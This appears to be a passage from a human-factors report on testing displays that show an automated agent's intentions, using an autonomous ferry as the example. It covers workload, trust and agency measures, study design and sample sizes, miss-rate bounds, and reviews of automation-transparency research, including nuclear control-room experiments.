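A response can be quick but clumsy, as the takeover studies showed. The tester could record how close the ferry came to each vessel, how sharply it slowed, and whether the operator had to reverse their first command. The distance to every vessel matters because a manoeuvre that avoids one boat can endanger another. The tester should score the choice of manoeuvre separately, since a ferry that turns the wrong way may still avoid a collision by luck.

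### Workload

People fill in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) after finishing a task, rating it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. The original version weights the scales by their importance to the person, but many researchers average them without weights.

An average across scales can hide which one changed, which for the in-car assistant was frustration. A rating at the end of a session can also miss a short overload, such as 15 frantic seconds in an otherwise quiet half-hour. Tatasciore and colleagues instead asked for a single rating from 1 to 10 after every mission, which let them compare missions on which the software was more or less confident. People shouldn't have to answer such a question during an emergency, so the tester has to ask it immediately afterwards.

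Low workload is good only if performance holds up, because an operator who has stopped checking plans also has a low workload. High workload can be a warning that awareness is falling. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people using uncrewed vehicles for an inspection. Even so, a team needs to measure the two separately to know whether a display has improved awareness or just made the work feel easier.

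### Trust and reliance

In trust questionnaires, people rate how far they agree with statements about the system. Tatasciore and colleagues used six statements with a five-point scale. Their plan-approval experiment showed that a higher score doesn't mean people catch more wrong advice.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. Someone may distrust a route planner and still accept its routes because checking them would take too long, or because they think they would do worse on their own. Counting acceptances, overrides and interruptions doesn't explain why people acted as they did. An operator who accepts a route may have relied on the software, or may have checked the route and agreed with it.

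One way to tell whether people followed the advice or already agreed with it is to record their own choice before showing the advice, then count how often they switch. The drawback is that this gives them time to think that they might not have at work. A useful test of trust pairs the same display with a reliable agent and an unreliable one. If the display raises trust in both by the same amount, it has reassured people without helping them judge the agent.

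### Sense of agency

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much they felt they had caused or controlled an event. Their answers can depend on how well things went. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes a preliminary experiment in which people steered a partly automated robot past obstacles on a screen. They felt more in control when they had more authority over the robot and when they performed better. Showing them what the automation intended to do did not affect their feeling of control, whereas the messages in the Le Goff experiments increased it.

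A computer can also make people feel more in control by overruling them. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which a computer ignored players' wrong commands. When slow responses made the game very difficult, players felt a stronger sense of agency with this help than when the game carried out every command.

Intentional binding can be used to measure people's sense of control without asking them about it. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the two events as closer together than they were. Berberian and colleagues describe the original experiment by Haggard and co-workers, in which the tone came 250 milliseconds after the key press. Participants used a rotating clock hand to report when each event seemed to happen. On average, they judged the key press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 46 milliseconds too early, which shortened the apparent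 interval to 189 milliseconds. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made their finger twitch instead, the apparent interval grew to 308 milliseconds.

Berberian's group later tested binding in a flight simulator with four levels of autopilot assistance. As automation increased, participants judged the interval between action and result to be longer and reported feeling less in control. The agreement between the two measures suggests that binding can be used to detect degrees of control in a fairly realistic task.

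Researchers disagree about what produces the effect. Haggard and colleagues attributed it to intention, because it appeared with voluntary movements and reversed with involuntary ones. Buehner and Humphreys argued in 2009 that causality is the critical factor, and that people perceive two events as closer in time when they believe one caused the other. The two explanations are hard to separate because a voluntary key press is normally also the cause of the tone. Other experiments complicate the intention explanation. People also show binding when they watch someone else act, and Moore and colleagues found that a cue before an involuntary movement could change the interval people perceived.

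Researchers also disagree about how long an interval binding can span. Early studies found that binding weakened as the interval grew, which suggested that it occurs only over fractions of a second. Buehner and Humphreys found binding at intervals of up to four seconds, and it became stronger as the interval grew. They attributed the earlier limit to the clock method. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the relevant period depends on the delays people expect in a given task.

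If binding reflects causal belief, a strong effect would show that an operator thought their command made the ferry stop, but not that they felt in control of the ferry. Whatever binding reflects, measuring it requires an action by the person and a result soon afterwards, so it can't be used to assess a plan that takes effect ten minutes after approval. There is also little to measure when the operator correctly leaves the ferry alone. For most intent displays, ratings are more practical.

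### Measures for each task

| Task | Primary measure | Supporting measures | Misleading measure when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Share of planted flaws that people find, and acceptance of right and wrong advice as separate counts | d′ and c, decision times for acceptances and rejections, quality of the plan finally approved | Trust ratings, or total correct decisions when most advice is right |
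| Near-term anticipation | Share of correct predictions at each lead time, with a separate score for departures from the plan | SAGAT or SPAM questions about the future, confidence in each prediction, unnecessary interventions | SART, or time spent looking at the display |
| Immediate response | Share of events with the right response inside the decision window, including doing nothing when that is right | Spread of response times, time to first glance, closest approach to any hazard, reversed commands | Average response time, or a feeling of control |

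## Designing the study and reading its results

A measure can show that operators did better with a new display, but the design of the study determines whether the company can tell that the display was the reason. The ferry company has to decide what to compare its display with, how often the software should be wrong, who uses which version, who takes part and where the test happens.

### The comparison display

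The best comparison is the same interface without the intent information. To test the notice of Ferry 3's next turn, the company should remove only the notice and keep the map, the approved route and the controls. If operators predict more turns correctly with the notice than without it, the notice is the likely cause. Comparing the new interface with a cluttered old one can help the company decide whether to replace the old one, but operators might improve just because the new screen is tidier.

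*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) includes a comparison that is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. Seventy-two students steered a simulated ship online with advice from software called Caskade. The instructions explained which factors Caskade considered, and students followed its advice more often than people in an earlier experiment had. But the researchers had also changed the software so that its advice took account of the collision rules. The increase could have come from the instructions, the new advice or differences between the two groups of people. The next experiment allowed a cleaner comparison because only half the participants saw Caskade's confidence in its advice. The confidence display gave no benefit.

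Extra information usually appears alongside a recommendation, so it is hard to tell which one affected the decision. The experiment in *Deciphering automation transparency* separated their effects. Doing the same for the ferry's route would mean testing four versions of the display: passing distances alone, "South recommended" alone, both, and neither. If operators choose equally well with the distances alone, the company can drop the recommendation and avoid the risk that people simply agree with it.

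Few researchers have separated the contents of a display this way. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, all of which compared a less informative display with more informative ones. This design can show that adding predictions to reasons helps, but not whether the predictions alone would have been enough.

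### How often the software is wrong

If the agent in a study is always right, the study can only show whether people let good actions go ahead. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, treats routine performance and performance when the automation fails as separate outcomes. Display studies should measure both separately, because a design can improve one and harm the other.

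Frequent failures provide more data from each person but make people suspicious. When failures are rare, the tester needs more people. In the plan-approval experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, each person judged about 50 wrong recommendations, enough to estimate how often that person rejected them. Caskade recommended the wrong direction on only 4 of 32 occasions, so each person's rejection rate for wrong advice had to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

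Each participant can also experience a first failure only once, and is on guard afterwards. In the crossing experiment with misleading displays, 35% of 60 people walked into the road the first time a car failed to yield. With one such trial per person, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 48%. A study would need about 73 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that another display cut the rate from 35% to 15%.

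The failure rate can also change how useful a display appears. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) describes four experiments that varied both an agent's reliability and its transparency. In two of them, the effect of one depended on the other. Short's own experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, used snowfall forecasts that were right 70% or 90% of the time. Showing the raw data behind the forecast tended to help more when the forecasts were less reliable. A company that tests its display only with unusually unreliable software may therefore overestimate the display's benefit.

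An error planted in a study should change what the person ought to do. Short's participants had to close a school if at least six inches of snow would fall. A forecast of three inches when five fell was wrong but harmless, because the school should have stayed open anyway. A forecast of four inches when six fell was also off by two inches, but it led to the wrong decision.

The tester also has to know whether participants could have caught the error. In Short's first experiment, the raw data agreed with the forecast, so it couldn't expose a mistake. In the second, the raw data could contradict the forecast, so an attentive person could notice. For the ferry, a cargo ship that turns without warning tests how operators cope with a surprise, while a route that doesn't account for a rowing race shown on the screen tests whether the display helps them find a flaw.

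Researchers must also choose what to tell participants about failures. Pharmer and colleagues told participants that Caskade was reliable but not perfect, without giving the rate. If participants know that an error is coming in the next ten minutes, a good result shows only that someone looking for the error can find it. If nobody mentions failures, the first one shows how unprepared people respond, which is useful for a display meant for the public. For a display meant for trained operators, it is best to tell participants what operators will learn about failures in training.

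### Who uses which version

In a within-person design, each participant uses both displays. The tester compares each person's results on one display with their results on the other, so differences in skill between people matter much less. The drawback is that what people learn from the first display can carry over to the second. An operator who has read the planner's reasons for 20 routes may understand the planner well enough to find flaws later without seeing its reasons.

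Half the participants should start with the display that shows reasons and half with the one that doesn't, using two different but equally difficult sets of scenarios. If people who start with the reasons do unusually well once the reasons are removed, averaging over the two orders will understate the benefit of showing them. Comparing only each participant's first display is then cleaner, but it uses half as many results.

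In a between-person design, each participant uses only one display. This suits studies of training, written instructions and first failures, because people can't forget what they have learned. A study can also combine between-person and within-person designs. In the experiment in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, everyone used both low and high transparency, but only some participants received feedback on their trust. If their trust was inappropriate, the feedback told them to take their time and check the display carefully. They might have kept checking carefully after the feedback stopped, so comparing the same person with and without feedback would have been unreliable.

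Testing two features together can show whether a display helps only in certain conditions. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory studied transparent and opaque displays for pilots, along with voluntary and forced handoffs to the automation. With all four combinations, a tester can check whether an explanation helps pilots more when the automation takes over unasked.

### How many people

For a within-person comparison, the effect size is the average difference between the two displays, divided by the standard deviation of people's differences. If operators find a flaw 4 seconds sooner on average, and their individual differences have a standard deviation of 8 seconds, the effect is 0.5, which researchers usually call medium. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the two-sided 5% level, a tester needs about

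**((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.5)² + 2 = 33.4**

or 34 people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The extra two people allow for the fact that the tester has to estimate the standard deviation from the same small sample.

Detecting an effect half as large would take about 128 people. A between-person test of the original 4-second benefit would also take about 128, or 64 in each group, if people's times with the two displays correlate at 0.5. With a higher correlation, the within-person design saves even more participants.

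The studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review had between 10 and 176 participants. A within-person study with 10 people has only about a 29% chance of detecting a medium effect, so the display may still help even if the study finds no significant difference.

### Students or professionals

Tests with students can show whether a symbol is legible, whether two arrows are easy to confuse, or whether highlighting speeds up a search. Professionals are necessary when the task depends on knowledge or habits that students lack. A marine pilot may notice that a route doesn't account for the tide, or may overlook a new warning because they are used to looking elsewhere.

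Twelve of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used non-experts, typically students or local residents who received course credit or payment. Only four used experts, and in two of those the experts were ordinary car drivers.

Professionals are hard to recruit. A within-person study with 12 of them has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Giving each person more trials makes their average more precise but doesn't show how much other professionals would differ from these 12. The company could use students to eliminate poor designs, then test the best one or two with its operators.

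### Video, virtual reality, simulator or field

| Setting | What a good result supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Video | People can work out what the agent will do when they watch closely | Whether they would notice the signal while busy, or move in time |
| Virtual reality | People time their movements well around a moving agent, even in situations too dangerous to stage | Whether they would take the same risks when the agent could hurt them |
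| Simulator | Operators can use the display with realistic controls and workload, including in emergencies | How they would respond after months of uneventful work |
| Field | The display works with real glare, noise, weather and interruptions | How people would respond in emergencies too rare or dangerous to include |

A sound result in one setting may not carry over to another. Signalling a robot's goal helped people who watched videos of the robot in Dragan and Srinivasa's study, but it did not help the walkers in Goyal and colleagues' corridor study, who already knew where the robot was going.

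### What a test without misses can rule out

For an urgent warning, an average improvement isn't enough, because the company also needs to know how often operators miss it altogether. Suppose that operators respond correctly and in time to all 60 stop warnings in a simulator test. If they really miss a share *p* of such warnings, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through the test without a miss is

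**(1 − p)⁶⁰**

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The test therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the true miss rate, although the rate could be much lower. When there are no misses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To lower the bound to 1%, the company would need 299 trials without a miss, and for 0.1% it would need almost 3,000. A single miss in 60 trials would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

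A 5% miss rate may be tolerable when operators review plans, because someone can still spot the flaw after departure and hold the ferry. Operators seldom get a second chance to respond to an urgent warning. Ten ferries that each make an automatic stop every two hours produce about five stop warnings an hour. Suppose one warning in 100 requires the operator to intervene, for example because a ship is close behind, and operators miss 5% of those. They would then miss an emergency about every 400 hours, or once a month if the ferries run 12 hours a day. A display could speed up the average response by half a second without changing that rate.

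The 60 trials are also unlikely to be independent if ten operators complete six each. Suppose that one operator in ten always misses the warning, perhaps because they can't hear the alert tone. A group of ten would have a 35% chance of including no such operator, and the test could then show no misses however many trials each person did. With 60 people doing one trial each, that chance would be about 0.2%.

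Few companies could stage 3,000 emergencies, so testing alone can't establish that misses are rare enough. The ferry still has to stop safely if nobody responds. If the agent has no safe default, the company needs another safeguard as well as a good test result.

### What the reviews found

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) found only five studies that had varied an agent's transparency. Showing the agent's reasons generally improved people's performance, but in some cases further information made it worse. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness. A 2020 review by Bhaskara and colleagues, also of five studies, found signs that people used transparent automation more accurately, but more information didn't consistently improve performance.

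Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments in safety-critical fields published between 2000 and January 2021. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. The overall trend favoured transparency, and only two studies found an increase in workload. However, the studies reported their statistics too inconsistently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. The conclusion is therefore based on how many studies favoured transparency and how many did not, which gives little idea of how large the benefits were.

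The review sorts the studies by what participants had to do. The third column below roughly matches those roles to the three tasks that intent displays serve.

| Participants' role | Studies | Closest task | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | Planning | Generally better decisions without more workload. Decision times rose in some studies and fell in others |
| Supervise the agent and step in when needed | 5 | Near-term anticipation, with some immediate response | Mostly better awareness and performance, often with less workload. One robot study found only more workload |
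| Monitor without stepping in | 6 | Near-term anticipation | Mixed awareness and workload results. Only one study measured performance, and it found no benefit |

Planning has the best support, although only one of the six proposal studies measured situation awareness. The monitoring studies are weak evidence about anticipation because participants had no task that used their predictions. For immediate response, the closest evidence comes from operators who steered drones away from hazards and control-room crews who dealt with plant upsets. The review covered only people who use an agent, so it has no evidence about bystanders.

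A meta-analysis by Sargent, Walter and Wickens (2023) pooled a much larger set of results. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, says it included 81 studies. The effects below are those Short reports for adding or increasing transparency. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Overall | Routine work | When the automation failed |
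|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors both when the automation worked and when it failed, but by less than half as much in failures. An average taken mostly from routine work would therefore overstate the benefit during failures, when a supervisor is most needed.

The increase in dependence when the automation failed is harder to interpret. If it means people kept following the failing automation, errors should have risen, but they fell. The two figures may come from different experiments, or the experiments may have measured dependence differently. Either way, a designer can't treat greater dependence as a benefit without knowing whether the automation was reliable enough to justify it.

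Rajabiyazdi's own *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, also from 2023, is much less encouraging. She found 46 eligible experiments but thought many weren't comparable, because one might add a single kind of information while another added three. In one analysis, she pooled ten comparable studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average, though with so few studies this doesn't prove that it has no effect.

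The two meta-analyses addressed somewhat different questions. Sargent and colleagues combined many kinds of transparency, so their average covers designs that have little in common. Rajabiyazdi compared similar designs but had far less data. She also had not yet assessed publication bias, which inflates the pooled average because journals are more likely to publish favourable results. The two meta-analyses draw partly on the same experiments, so neither independently confirms the other.

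The ferry company still has to test its own design, because even a reliable average would not predict the effect of a new display. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average effect is 0.4 and the true effects of different displays have a standard deviation of 0.4. About 95% of new displays would then have effects between −0.4 and 1.2, and about one in six would make performance worse.

### The nuclear control-room studies

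*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Few studies have used participants as qualified or equipment as realistic.

The first two experiments studied controllers, protection systems, interlocks (which block unsafe actions) and other automation that controls individual parts of the plant. The more transparent interfaces showed the automation's activity beside the component it was controlling. They also included detailed displays for particular controllers and spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

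According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews using these interfaces responded faster to upsets, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, crews rated their situation awareness higher when the spoken messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed, but not when the messages covered only what had failed.

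In the third experiment, one automated agent ran procedures for the whole plant, including starting it from cold. Some crews had to infer what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. Others had two extra displays showing the current step, alerts, planned actions and a history of what the agent had done. These displays provided almost exactly what an intent display is supposed to provide, but they did not improve awareness, workload or goal achievement. Crews with the displays even detected fewer deviations and checked less of the plant's information.

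Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews couldn't monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. In the earlier experiments, much of the added information appeared beside the component it described, so crews could check the automation and the equipment in one glance.

This explanation is plausible, but the type of automation changed along with the display. Supervising an agent that runs the whole plant may be harder however its intentions are displayed. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to test the same agent with its next action shown on the normal plant displays, on a separate screen, and not at all. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending their favourable results to agents.

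The ferry company has good reason to draw "left at red buoy" on the map its operators already use instead of adding a screen for the software's intentions. It should also measure whether operators still notice other vessels. If it questions them only about Ferry 3's next turn, a display that keeps them from looking at anything else could score well.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

Preference ratings measure only whether people like a display. Rajabiyazdi cites an experiment by Adhikari and colleagues (2019) in which people who saw more of a model's reasoning performed worse but reported understanding it better. If that study had collected only ratings, the version that worsened performance would have looked like the better design.

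If the agent never fails, a participant can get a perfect score by agreeing with everything. Claims that a display supports oversight should therefore include how many failures participants faced and what share they caught. A study without failures can still show that people work faster or feel less frustrated.

Results from a single session can be misleadingly low or high. People may do badly because the symbols are new, or well because a new display holds their attention. After several weeks they may understand the display better but look at it less. A company that plans to use a display every day should test people again after they have got used to it, and include a failure in the later session.

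A sound test of one task can also be weak evidence about another. Someone who can find a flaw in a ferry route in three minutes may not be able to interrupt an emergency stop in 15 seconds. The experiment by Tatasciore and Loft showed that even within plan approval, a result from an unhurried test may not hold under time pressure. The ferry company needs separate results for its route comparison, turn notice and stop warning, each obtained under the time limit operators will face at work.
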